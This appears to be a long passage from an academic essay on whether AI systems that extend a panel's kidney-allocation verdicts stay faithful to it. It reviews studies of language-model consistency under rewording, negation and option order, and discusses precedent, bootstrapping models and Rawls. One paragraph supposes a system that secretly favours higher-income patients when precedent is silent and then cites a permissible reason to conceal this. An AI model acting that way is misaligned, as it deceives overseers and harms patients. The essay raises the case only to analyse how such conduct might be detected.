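Nokhiz and colleagues argue more generally that builders have to demonstrate a model's coherence before aligning it. Efforts to align a model, they say, usually assume that builders can guide it towards some stable set of values. If the model contradicts its own commitments whenever the wording changes, it has no such set to adjust, and alignment becomes "a moving target". They add that the main schools of ethics all require coherence in some form: principles that apply to everyone in duty-based ethics, a stable ranking of outcomes in consequentialism, and a steady character in virtue ethics.

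When a kidney system answers two wordings of the same question differently, one of the answers must differ from the panel's verdict. If its answers conflict on a share c of cases, its average agreement over the two wordings can be at most 1 − c/2. For the 90% system, whose answers conflict on 18% of cases, the maximum is 91%. A moderately incoherent system can therefore still agree closely with the panel, so calling coherence a precondition is too strong if alignment means matching verdicts.

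The argument is stronger if alignment means that people can rely on the system in cases nobody has checked. A builder who finds that the system gives too little weight to dependents can correct it only if that weight is consistent. If the weight changes with the wording, a correction tested on one wording may not work on another.

What the system has to be coherent with also matters. Nokhiz and colleagues had three small open models answer from the standpoint of a given ethical school, and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons among the answers. A model could pass that test by being a consistent utilitarian, but a kidney panel would want it to be consistent with the panel's own decisions, which the test does not measure.

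In Caputo's account, coherence develops as cases accumulate. A rule such as "give the kidney to whoever would benefit most" is vague at first. Judges find and resolve its ambiguities one case at a time, and their reasons guide whoever faces the next case. On this view, builders can start without a coherent system, because deciding cases helps give a rule a definite meaning.

That process does not guarantee that different panels will converge on the same meaning. Two panels could agree on the decided pair and then disagree on the pair with a worker, one choosing A and the other B. Each could then build a perfectly consistent case base while disagreeing with the other about a growing number of patients. When the precedents support several rules equally well, Caputo says, judges choose among them by appeal to justice, policy or principle. Software making the same choice would need to get those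 values from a source other than the precedents.

### Consistent around the wrong values

The main objection to this view is that a system can be perfectly coherent and have nothing to do with what the judges value. Philosophers call this the isolation objection, and they first raised it against theories that count beliefs as justified, or even true, because they fit together. The events in a well-constructed novel fit together without being true. The waiting-time rule for allocating kidneys illustrates the same problem.

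Defenders of the view reply that the system's answers must be consistent with decisions people have already made, as well as with each other. The waiting-time rule fails that test. This is a good reply for new cases that the earlier decisions settle. The system could still apply the wrong values to other cases without anyone noticing, so the strength of the objection depends on how many cases those decisions leave open.

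A system could follow precedent whenever precedent settles which of two patients to pick, but pick the one with the higher income whenever precedent leaves the choice open, then cite some permissible reason, such as working hours. No check against the panel's decisions would reveal this, though a comparison with new human verdicts might.

Builders could make the system treat its own verdicts as precedents as well. It would then have to handle similar open pairs in the same way, which meets the fairness complaint. But its first choice on an open question would bind all later ones, even though no judge had endorsed it. Counting only the panel's decisions as precedents avoids this, but the system may then treat two similar patients differently. A sensible compromise is for the system's verdicts to bind it provisionally, until the panel reviews them.

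### How far a few decisions reach

We can calculate the reach of a case base for a simple kidney model. The model uses the five features of the first kidney pair: years gained, dependents, waiting time, working hours and weight. On each feature, patient A may be ahead, patient B may be ahead, or they may tie, which gives 3⁵ = 243 patterns. Excluding the pattern in which every feature ties, and counting each pattern and its mirror image as one, leaves 121. In 31 of these, only one patient is ahead on any feature. The other 90 are contested, with each patient ahead on at least one feature.

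In that first pair, A was ahead on years, dependents and weight, and B was ahead on waiting time and working hours. If the panel chooses A and gives no reason, the a fortiori rule settles only five of the 90 contested patterns, including the pair itself. If the panel says it chose A because of the extra years, the reason model settles 20, because A then only needs to be ahead on years and at least tied on dependents and weight. The other 70 stay open. The unlimited reinterpretation that Mullins worries about would reduce the 20 to five again.

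The choice of cases matters more than their number. Suppose the builders ask the panel about a pair in which A is ahead only on years gained and B is ahead on the other four features. If the panel chooses A, its verdict settles all 65 contested patterns in which the patients differ on years gained, even if the panel gives no reason. If it chooses B, the verdict settles only the pattern the builders asked about. Lopsided questions like this may settle little, but a few surprising answers to them can settle more patterns than a hundred verdicts on balanced pairs.

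In the data van Woerkom and colleagues studied, a few cases often forced most of the outcomes. They call a case a landmark if no other case already forces its outcome, and they prove that the landmarks alone force everything the full case base forces. Of the 907 cases labelled by a fixed risk rule, only six were landmarks. A panel that decides hundreds of similar pairs may therefore add very little.

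More factors make the problem much harder. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) discusses a legal model with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible cases. A later court can therefore nearly always find some factor that distinguishes its case from a precedent. The paper proposes dividing each case into smaller issues with no more than five factors each, so that an issue needs at most 32 precedents. Fewer than 150 precedents would then be enough for the whole model. A kidney panel could similarly judge medical benefit and family need separately before combining them, though this works only if its view of one does not depend on the other.

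Feng and colleagues started from 33 questions, which is very few by this standard. In the experiment by Morello and colleagues, even about 160 precedents on one narrow legal question left roughly 14% of new cases with no applicable precedent.

These counts also treat every advantage as equal in size, although gaining five years of life is different from gaining one. Once amounts count, a choice of A with a five-year advantage does not settle a pair in which the advantage is four. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that when two features have no upper limit, no finite case base can settle every case. Suppose that, in a pair of kidney patients, A's advantage in years is larger than any the panel has ever passed over, and B's extra wait is longer than any it has ever overridden. No past decision then forces a verdict for either patient. Capping the amounts can remove the problem, but a panel would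 most want to be consulted on the pairs near the extremes.

A system that checks precedent can at least recognise such pairs and pass them to the panel, whose verdict then extends the case base. The Dutch national police have used the a fortiori rule in a similar arrangement, as part of a program that helps people classify web shops.

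## What consistency tests ask and how models do on them

A builder can check a verdict against precedent only where the panel has already decided something that bears on it, whereas checks of internal consistency work on any pair of patients. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduced such checks for models that nobody can score against known answers. Their method builds on a form of software testing in which engineers run a program on related inputs and look for outputs that cannot all be right. Each check is a rule of this form:

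P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In a consistency test, if the questions x stand in relation P, the model's answers f(x) must stand in relation Q. For instance, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the test cannot show which.

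The scores from that study are now out of date. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, changed its evaluation by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 6.1% of positions when the board was merely rotated or mirrored. In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record.

Fluri and colleagues assume that every question has a right answer, even if nobody knows it. For a kidney pair, the panel's verdict can serve as that answer only if the panel would give the same verdict under both wordings. If the panel would change its verdict with the wording, the system's inconsistency is not evidence that it misrepresents the panel.

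### Asking the same question again

The simplest check repeats the question word for word. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. If there are K possible verdicts and the system gives verdict k in a share pₖ of its answers, the normalised entropy of those answers is

NE = −(1 / log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

This measure is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when every possible answer is equally common. A kidney system that chooses A in 14 of 15 runs scores 0.35, so a single stray answer has a large effect.

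Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge 200 dilemmas 15 times each. The average entropy of each model's verdicts ranged from 0.043 for GPT-4.1 to 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five newer frontier models 100 moral scenarios three times each. The yes-or-no verdict varied on zero to seven scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) reports that models do not always rank the same kidney candidates in the same order when asked again.

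A builder can reduce this variation by turning down the randomness or taking the most common of several answers. But close cases are still close, and the uncertainty can reappear when the wording changes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, a dilemma with an entropy of 0.4 was about twice as likely to get a different verdict when reworded as one with an entropy of 0.05.

### Rewording the question

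A paraphrase check changes the wording and keeps the facts. "Patient B has waited seven years" might become "Patient B joined the list seven years ago". The usual measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = cases in which the verdict changes / cases tested

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 dilemmas from the AmItheAsshole forum. One language model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and the four tested models together gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault. Some rewrites were surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the narrator's voice, by retelling the story in the third person or by removing the forum's jargon from a first-person account. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed and, for comparison, the percentage of dilemmas on which three runs of the original text did not all produce the same verdict.

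| Model | Repeats differ | Surface edits | Change of narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than repetition does, since the 7.5% flip rate lies within the range of 4% to 13% for repeats. That comparison makes the models look too consistent, because the two rates measure different things. The rate for repeats is how often three answers fail to match, while the flip rate is how often one new answer differs from the majority of three. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and a single alternative otherwise, three repeats will fail to match in about 14% of cases, but a fourth answer will differ from the majority in only about 6%. Noise alone should therefore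 produce a flip rate well below the rate for repeats. DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.2% could still be mostly noise, but GPT-4.1's 7.3% could not, so even trivial edits seem to have changed some of its verdicts.

In all four models, changing the narrator has a larger effect than noise can explain. A hospital could see a similar effect if its software read letters written by some patients and a nurse's summaries for others.

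The format of the answer also affected the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where the instructions appeared in the prompt. Verdicts from these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. When the models gave free advice with no instruction to judge, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Part of that drop may come from how the advice was classified, because another model sorted it into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample.

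Larger swings appear when models act as agents, carrying out a task instead of commenting on a story. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models on three such tasks. In one, the model monitors a chemical plant and must decide whether to stop a leak without the approval its instructions require. They wrote five versions of each scenario, ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity, and measured how much the share of runs with a given verdict varied between versions:

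variance due to wording = max(0, s² − p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here s² is the observed variance between versions, p̄ is the average share, and n is the number of runs per version. The subtracted term is the variance that chance alone would produce, so the formula corrects for noise. In the worst case, at one level of severity, rewording alone moved a frontier model's verdict rate by 99 percentage points, so wording can still decide the outcome in some situations.

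### Negating the question

When there is one kidney for two patients, "Who should go without?" is the exact reverse of "Who should receive it?". Negating a statement may not give an exact reverse, because someone who would decide by coin toss could consistently reject both "Patient A should receive the kidney" and "Patient A should not receive the kidney".

Let p₀ be the share of runs in which a system agrees that somebody should do something, and p₁ the share in which it agrees that they should not. If the system must treat the action as either right or wrong, consistency requires

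p₀ + p₁ = 1

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) ran this check on 16 models and 14 dilemmas. The total was 0.92 for American commercial models and 1.16 for a group of Chinese models. It was only 0.46 for four small open models, because they rejected most statements of either kind. These rejections could have reflected the view that the actions were permissible but not required, but human coders found that view in only one of the 198 responses they read from across the 16 models.

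A total near 1 is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because answering by coin toss also gives 1 (0.5 + 0.5) and errors in opposite directions can cancel out across dilemmas. One dilemma was whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The American commercial models agreed in 40% of runs that he should and in 2% that he should not, a total of 0.42, even though their total over all the dilemmas was close to 1.

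Newer models were not always more consistent. Elkins and Chun also measured the largest swing in each model's apparent support for an action across four framings, two of which changed more than the negation. The swing was 18 points for GPT-5.1 and 37 for its successor, GPT-5.2. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not reduce the swings. Reasoning before answering reduced the swing for one model, Grok 4.1, from 47 points to 20.

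### Reversing the options

A builder can use the flip rate here too. A system that always picks whoever comes first would flip on every pair.

Dickerson and colleagues made this swap on only 14 kidney pairs, too few to show where order matters most. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used 15,000 pairs of written arguments and asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model which argument was better. Where people rated the two arguments almost equally, the small model changed its choice when the order was swapped on 35.1% of pairs, and the large one on 16.6%. Where people clearly preferred one argument, the rates were 22.7% for the small model and 2.6% for the large one. Order thus affected the large model mainly when the arguments were closely matched, but it affected the small model even when one was clearly better. If a kidney system were tested mostly on pairs with a clear favorite, order effects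 would look rarer than they are among closely matched patients.

Greater consistency on one task may not carry over to another. The training that more than halved the small model's order flips on moral dilemmas raised its flip rate from about 30% to 38.5% when it compared arguments.

### Building chains

Transitivity fails when a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a builder asks about every pair among n patients, the measure is

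share of cycles = triples that form a cycle / [n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6]

Ten patients give 45 pairs to ask about and 120 triples to check for cycles. A system that tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about a triple are cycles. In practice, the scale therefore runs from 0 to 25%, not 100%.

Most published figures come from model judges that compare chatbot answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-3.5-Turbo violated transitivity in 21% to 23% of cases, not much better than chance, and GPT-4-Turbo in 4% to 8%. Both models are now obsolete. For somewhat later models, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

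Some cycles come from how a builder reads the model's answers. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues cut one model judge's rate of cycles and contradictory ties from 15.2% to 4.4% without retraining it. They used the probabilities the model assigned to each preference, which a bare verdict or declared tie leaves out.

The most recent test with moral content is much stricter. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, paired short descriptions of wrongs, such as cheating in a marathon or throwing a cat across a room, and asked five models which was worse. Each set contained seven wrongs, one for each of seven moral principles, which makes 21 pairs and 35 triples. Each model judged six sets in two presentation orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. A set of choices passed only if all 35 triples were free of cycles.

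By that standard, 36 of the 60 sets passed. Random choices would rarely pass, because fewer than 1 in 400 of the possible patterns of choices over seven items fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets passing. When Wasson and colleagues required the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 90% on every pair, only eight of the 60 sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

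Changing the presentation order also changed the model's ranking or its cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the results were averaged over all the sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Similarly, a builder who averages a kidney system's answers before checking them could find a stable set of priorities that the system never applies to any group of patients.

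A cycle need not come from carelessness. Take three patients and the rule "choose whoever is ahead on more features":

| Patient | Years gained | Years waited | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 2 |

A beats B on years gained and dependents. B beats C on years gained and years waited. C beats A on years waited and dependents. Each feature ranks the three consistently, but the rule that combines them produces a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in language models' preferences as the result of mixing several orderings that are each coherent. Wasson and colleagues tested a version of that idea by checking whether a model could be switching between rankings from one choice to the next. Only 13 of their 60 sets fitted, so this kind of mixing is unlikely to account for most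 of what they saw.

### Why the scores differ so much

Published results range from near-perfect consistency to contradiction in most comparisons. The highest contradiction rate mentioned so far is 78%, reported by Nokhiz and colleagues. For each of four scenarios, they gave GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B three queries from the standpoint of each of three ethical schools, then compared each set of three answers in pairs. The 78% comes from one scenario under one school, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Over the whole study, the tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%.

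The five models Madur tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) are at the other end. Each kept its verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, both with and without a "thinking mode" in which the model reasons before it answers. But ten pairs are very few. A model that changed its verdict on 20% of all paraphrases would still have a 38% chance of keeping it on at least nine of ten.

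Model size probably explains some of the gap. Nokhiz and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single good computer, and small models also did worst in the tests of negation and option order. But size cannot explain all of it, since Libert and colleagues found very large swings in frontier models.

The flip rate also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Madur asked for yes or no, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva allowed five answers, so a verdict could change in more ways. Across all their rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but only 58% of those changes affected whether the narrator was to blame at all. If the only verdicts had been to blame or not to blame, the flip rate would have been about 7%.

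Reasoning before answering has had mixed effects. It helped Grok with negation, but in Madur's paraphrase test, two models' scores fell from ten pairs to nine with thinking mode on. Turning on thinking mode changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model. The comparison between models is rough because average reasoning per answer ranged from 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four older reasoning models, which still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a test of answer formats.

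The most important difference is whether the variants are versions of the same question. In the scenario behind the 78%, someone must decide whether to tell a dying mother with dementia that her husband is dead. One query is whether lying to her is morally correct, with the objection that it violates a duty to tell the truth. Another is whether telling her the truth is morally correct, with the objection that it puts a rigid rule above her welfare. Because the two questions are about opposite actions, a person with a settled view should give them opposite answers.

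Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions between the statements in the answers, which is better than requiring the same yes or no. But they treat even small differences as contradictions. In their worked example, Llama first answers that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and then that it depends on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. They count this pair as a conflict because the first answer describes considerations and the second states an obligation. Most readers would see two hesitant versions of the same view. The 78% figure is therefore poor evidence that the models contradict themselves in most such cases, though it does show that their emphasis changes with the question.

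### Deciding which changes are irrelevant

Each of these checks depends on first deciding which changes should make no difference. In chess that decision is safe, because the rules guarantee that rotating a board without pawns or castling gives an equivalent position. Reversing the order of two patients is nearly as safe, since hardly anyone would argue that the order in which they are listed should determine who gets a kidney. The decision is harder when a change affects the content of the case.

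One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits removed a sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight in a dispute about body image. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. The study counted this as instability, but the models could equally have been responding to the loss of a relevant fact. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge a similar problem with the change of narrator, which can alter how responsible or distant the people in a story seem. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, but this doesn't show whether the surrounding details mattered.

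A clearer case is the part of Madur's study in which a scenario appears in three versions that differ in a personal characteristic, and any difference in verdict counts as inconsistency. The characteristics include race and religion, which few people would want to influence a verdict, but also age and criminal record. In the kidney choices that Dickerson and colleagues collected, most people favoured younger patients. A system that extended those people's judgments faithfully would fail a check that treated age as irrelevant.

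Even requiring transitivity involves a choice of values. A panel member might hold that a kidney should go to whichever patient is ahead on more features, and accept that this rule produces a cycle, and so no ranking, for some groups of three. Most people would probably abandon the rule when they saw this, since one of the three patients has to get the kidney. But the panel is entitled to judge which commitment to give up.

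Libert and colleagues define coherence relative to a target, the set of values a system is supposed to follow. They call a system coherent if its verdicts stay the same while the features relevant to the target stay the same, and respond to changes that the target treats as decisive. They argue that a tester can apply their checks without choosing a target. This is surely right for changes in punctuation, but for a full rewrite of a scenario, it holds only if no plausible set of values would treat the versions differently.

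A system can also treat too much as irrelevant, and one that ignores nearly everything will pass nearly every stability check. Libert and colleagues therefore added a test in which one relevant quantity, such as the harm from the chemical leak, rises step by step. The verdict may stay the same or change at some threshold, but it may not change back. In a kidney test, the builder could raise patient A's expected gain from five years to 30 while holding everything else fixed. A switch from B to A at 15 years would be acceptable, but a return to B at 20 would not. This test too rests on a value judgment, that more years can only strengthen A's claim. A panel would disagree if it thought 30 extra years less urgent than the patient's last five.

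The obvious remedy is to ask the judges before running any checks. A builder could show the panel pairs of descriptions that differ in one respect and ask whether that difference should be able to change the verdict. For example, the panel could say whether it matters that A's dependents are elderly, or only that there are two of them. The panel would rule on kinds of change and not on every case, so the work would be modest. But the checks would no longer be independent of human judgment, which was much of their appeal, and people's choices can show framing effects from features they would call irrelevant. If panel members disagree about a feature, the builder should report its flip rate separately, because some members would consider a changed verdict an error and others would consider it the right response.

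## The view that fidelity is to the judges' judgment with its errors removed

On the third view of fidelity, a case-extension system should give the verdict that a tired panel member would stand by after a night's rest, even if it differs from the recorded one.

This view needs an account of which verdicts are errors. Psychologists who study prediction treat unpredictable variation in a judge's verdicts as error and remove it with statistics. Philosophers ask what the judge would conclude under good conditions and after reflection. The two approaches can give different answers about the same case.

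### A formula in the judge's place

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, started from the observation that clinicians get bored, tired and distracted, so they may judge the same case differently on different days. Wavering of this kind can only make their predictions worse. Goldberg therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's past judgments and tested whether it predicted better than the clinician did. Psychologists call this a bootstrapping model. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated method of resampling data.)

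To build one for a kidney panel, the builders could ask a member to rate a few hundred patients and describe each patient by the same few numbers. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the member's ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × years gained + b₂ × dependents + b₃ × years waited

The regression uses no information about which ratings were right, so the formula's only advantage over the member is that it always gives the same rating to the same numbers. But it loses any skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as knowing that two symptoms matter only when they occur together. Whether the formula is more accurate than the member depends on which effect is larger.

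### The lens model equation

Psychologists compare the two effects with a framework called the lens model. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, explains that people often have to judge something they cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather, and that the available facts, or cues, are the "lens" through which they view it. The "judge" in this research is usually predicting a fact, not making a value judgment.

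A kidney doctor makes such a prediction when estimating how many years a patient will gain from a transplant. The cues might be the patient's age, weight and time on dialysis, and the outcome is the number of years the patient really gains. The lens model equation breaks the doctor's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Every symbol stands for a correlation. A value of 1 means two things rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

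- r_a is the judge's accuracy, or the correlation between the judge's estimates and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcome. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues.
- R_s is the judge's consistency. It is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the best linear formula for predicting those estimates from the cues. That second formula is the bootstrapping model.
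- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weighs the cues in the way that best predicts the outcome.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something that both formulas miss.

Suppose the doctor has G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0. The second term is then zero, and accuracy is

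r_a = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

If R_s rises to 1 and everything else stays the same, accuracy becomes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The doctor now applies the same weights with perfect consistency, without having learned anything new about transplants. The bootstrapping model also applies those weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is always G·R_e.

If the doctor also has some knowledge that the formulas leave out, the model's lead shrinks. With C = 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.71 ≈ 0.09, so the doctor's accuracy is 0.59. The model's accuracy is still 0.72, because the second term is zero when R_s is 1. In this example, C would have to exceed about 0.50 for the doctor to do better than the model.

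### How often the model wins

Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each read 861 patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics and already had diagnoses, so Goldberg could check the ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the predictions of the typical model of a psychologist correlated 0.31. The improvement was small, but 86% of the models correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still did.

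Goldberg's averages (G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08) also show why the gain was so small. Raising R_s to 1 increases the first term of the equation from 0.24 to 0.31, but it also removes the second term, which was about 0.045. The psychologists' departures from their own formulas therefore contained some knowledge, and losing it cancelled more than half of the benefit of consistency.

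Pooling the psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling each psychologist separately. The average of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error, so the model had little left to remove. A large kidney panel could also reduce random error by pooling its members' verdicts, but every member would then have to judge every case.

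Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 prediction tasks. On average, people's accuracy was 0.55 and their models' was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when people were less consistent and when the outcome was more predictable. It was 0.11 for novices but 0.01 for experts, whose judgments contained far more of the knowledge that a linear formula misses (C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices). These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because they were calculated from the cases used to fit the models. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test needs new cases.

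In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, because people making real decisions seldom get such help. Across the remaining 52 tasks, models gained an average of 0.07 over the people they imitated. The gain varied between fields:

| Field | Tasks | Average gain from using the model |
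|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 |
| Business | 10 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 |
| Other, including weather and sport | 13 | 0.13 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 |

The advantage did not appear in medicine and was tiny in business. In one of the medical studies, people estimated patients' IQ from inkblot tests and beat their own models by 0.14 to 0.19. In four weather-forecasting tasks, people and models did equally well. The high average for psychology is due in large part to two tasks in a single study of eight students, with listed gains of 0.73 and 0.67.

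Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the model did better than people in 42 of the 52 tasks. In the rounded figures they list for each task, the model did better in only 35, people did better in 11, and six were ties. When they repeated the analysis on 44 of the tasks with a correction for measurement error, the average gain rose to 0.23 and the pattern for expertise reversed, with experts gaining slightly more than novices. It is therefore reasonable to expect a modest gain from a bootstrapping model in most prediction tasks, but not to assume one for a particular group of doctors.

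### Considered judgments

In the philosophical version, the question is which of a person's moral judgments deserve trust. John Rawls gave an early answer in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he proposed to find reasonable principles for settling conflicts between people's interests by studying the verdicts of "competent moral judges". These are people of at least normal intelligence who know the facts, keep an open mind, try to allow for their own biases and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. Rawls did not define competence by the verdicts people reach, because that would make the argument circular.

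Even a competent judge's verdict counts only if it is a "considered judgment". Rawls set seven conditions, which a kidney panel's verdicts might or might not meet:

- The judge has nothing to fear from the decision.
- The judge has nothing to gain from it.
- The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical, and preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult kind.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
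- The judge feels certain.
- The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
- The judge did not reach the verdict by deliberately applying a set of ethical principles.

Rawls included the last condition because he wanted to use the verdicts to test principles. If a panel member chose patient A by following a written rule, the choice would not be evidence that the rule is good.

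The next step is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the verdicts the judges reached intuitively in each case. An explication fails if it contradicts a considered judgment or gives no answer where the judges gave one. For the kidney panel, "choose whoever gains more years" would fail if the panel confidently gave a kidney to someone who would gain fewer.

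An explication, like a bootstrapping model, starts from verdicts that people gave without a formula and produces something that can be applied consistently. The two differ mainly in how they treat error. Rawls removes unreliable verdicts before looking for principles and then requires the principles to fit the rest perfectly, whereas regression keeps all the verdicts and relies on their errors to cancel out.

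Rawls did not write his conditions for software, and they would be very strict for a kidney system. For instance, the choice between patients A and B fails the third condition because it was hypothetical, and the sixth because the respondents disagreed too much. A builder who kept only considered judgments in Rawls's sense would have a cleaner case base, but it would leave out most of the hard choices a hospital wants help with. The principles might still extend from easy cases to hard ones, but the hard verdicts would not be available to check them.

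### When the judgments can change too

Rawls later developed this approach into reflective equilibrium, in which one can settle a conflict between a principle and a verdict by changing either one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes the 1951 paper as an early attempt at the central question of his mature theory.

Suppose the panel adopts the principle that the kidney goes to whoever would gain more years. It then considers two patients. The first would gain 12 years and has waited one year, while the second would gain 11 and has waited nine. The members are sure that the second patient should get the kidney, so they amend the principle to ignore small differences in years gained. The amended principle conflicts with a verdict from last month, when they decided a similar case by a one-year difference in years gained. They review that case, conclude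 that they overlooked waiting time, and withdraw the verdict. They reach equilibrium when their principles and verdicts fit together and they no longer want to change either.

This process can correct errors that a bootstrapping model would preserve. Regression removes only the part of a judge's behaviour that the cues do not predict. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will make the same mistake. If a panel always marks down overweight patients because it overestimates their surgical risk, the model will do the same with perfect consistency. A panel that reflected on its verdicts could check the medical evidence and change its mind.

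Some philosophers, including Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, object that reaching equilibrium is not enough to make a view reasonable. A panel might start out convinced that people born in its own city deserve kidneys first. If the members hold this firmly enough, they can adjust all their other views to fit it and reach a perfect equilibrium. A defender could require the panel to start only from reasonable judgments, but then much of the justification for the result would come from the starting points.

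One reply is that a panel has not reflected fully until it has considered the arguments against its convictions, including how it would defend them to a patient born elsewhere. Doing so would probably remove many prejudices, but not necessarily all. Another reply is specific to case-extension systems. A panel in equilibrium can be wrong, as the objection shows, but a system faithful to that panel would be expected to reproduce its settled views, including the bad ones. Whether a hospital should use such a system is a separate question.

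A more serious problem for fidelity is that a panel could reach more than one equilibrium. In the example, the members withdrew last month's verdict, but keeping it and giving up the new one would also have restored the fit. Software that tried to work out the panel's reflective view would have to predict which verdict the members would give up, and their past verdicts might not be enough to tell.

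### The missing outcome

The case for bootstrapping models rests on outcomes that researchers could check. Goldberg knew that the models were more accurate than the psychologists because the patients had diagnoses. Goldberg also recommended the method for situations without such records, such as a suicide prevention centre that rarely learns what happened to its callers. Even there, the psychologist's prediction is right or wrong because each caller either attempts suicide or does not, whereas a verdict on who should get a kidney does not predict an outcome of this kind.

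Without an outcome, R_s is the only term in the lens model equation that can still be calculated, because R_e, G and C all require one. R_s measures how well a formula predicts the judge, not whether the formula improves on the judge. In the earlier example, raising R_s to 1 improved the doctor's predictions because G was high. Without an outcome, G is undefined, so the equation gives no reason to prefer the formula to the judge.

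Kaufmann and Wittmann's data include four tasks that are somewhat closer to value judgments, because the standard of accuracy was subjective. In one, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the standard was another physician's opinion. The average gain from using models was 0.03 in these four tasks, compared with 0.08 in the 33 tasks with an objective standard. The 95% confidence interval for the subjective tasks ran from −0.19 to 0.25, so they provide almost no evidence about whether models help when the standard is subjective.

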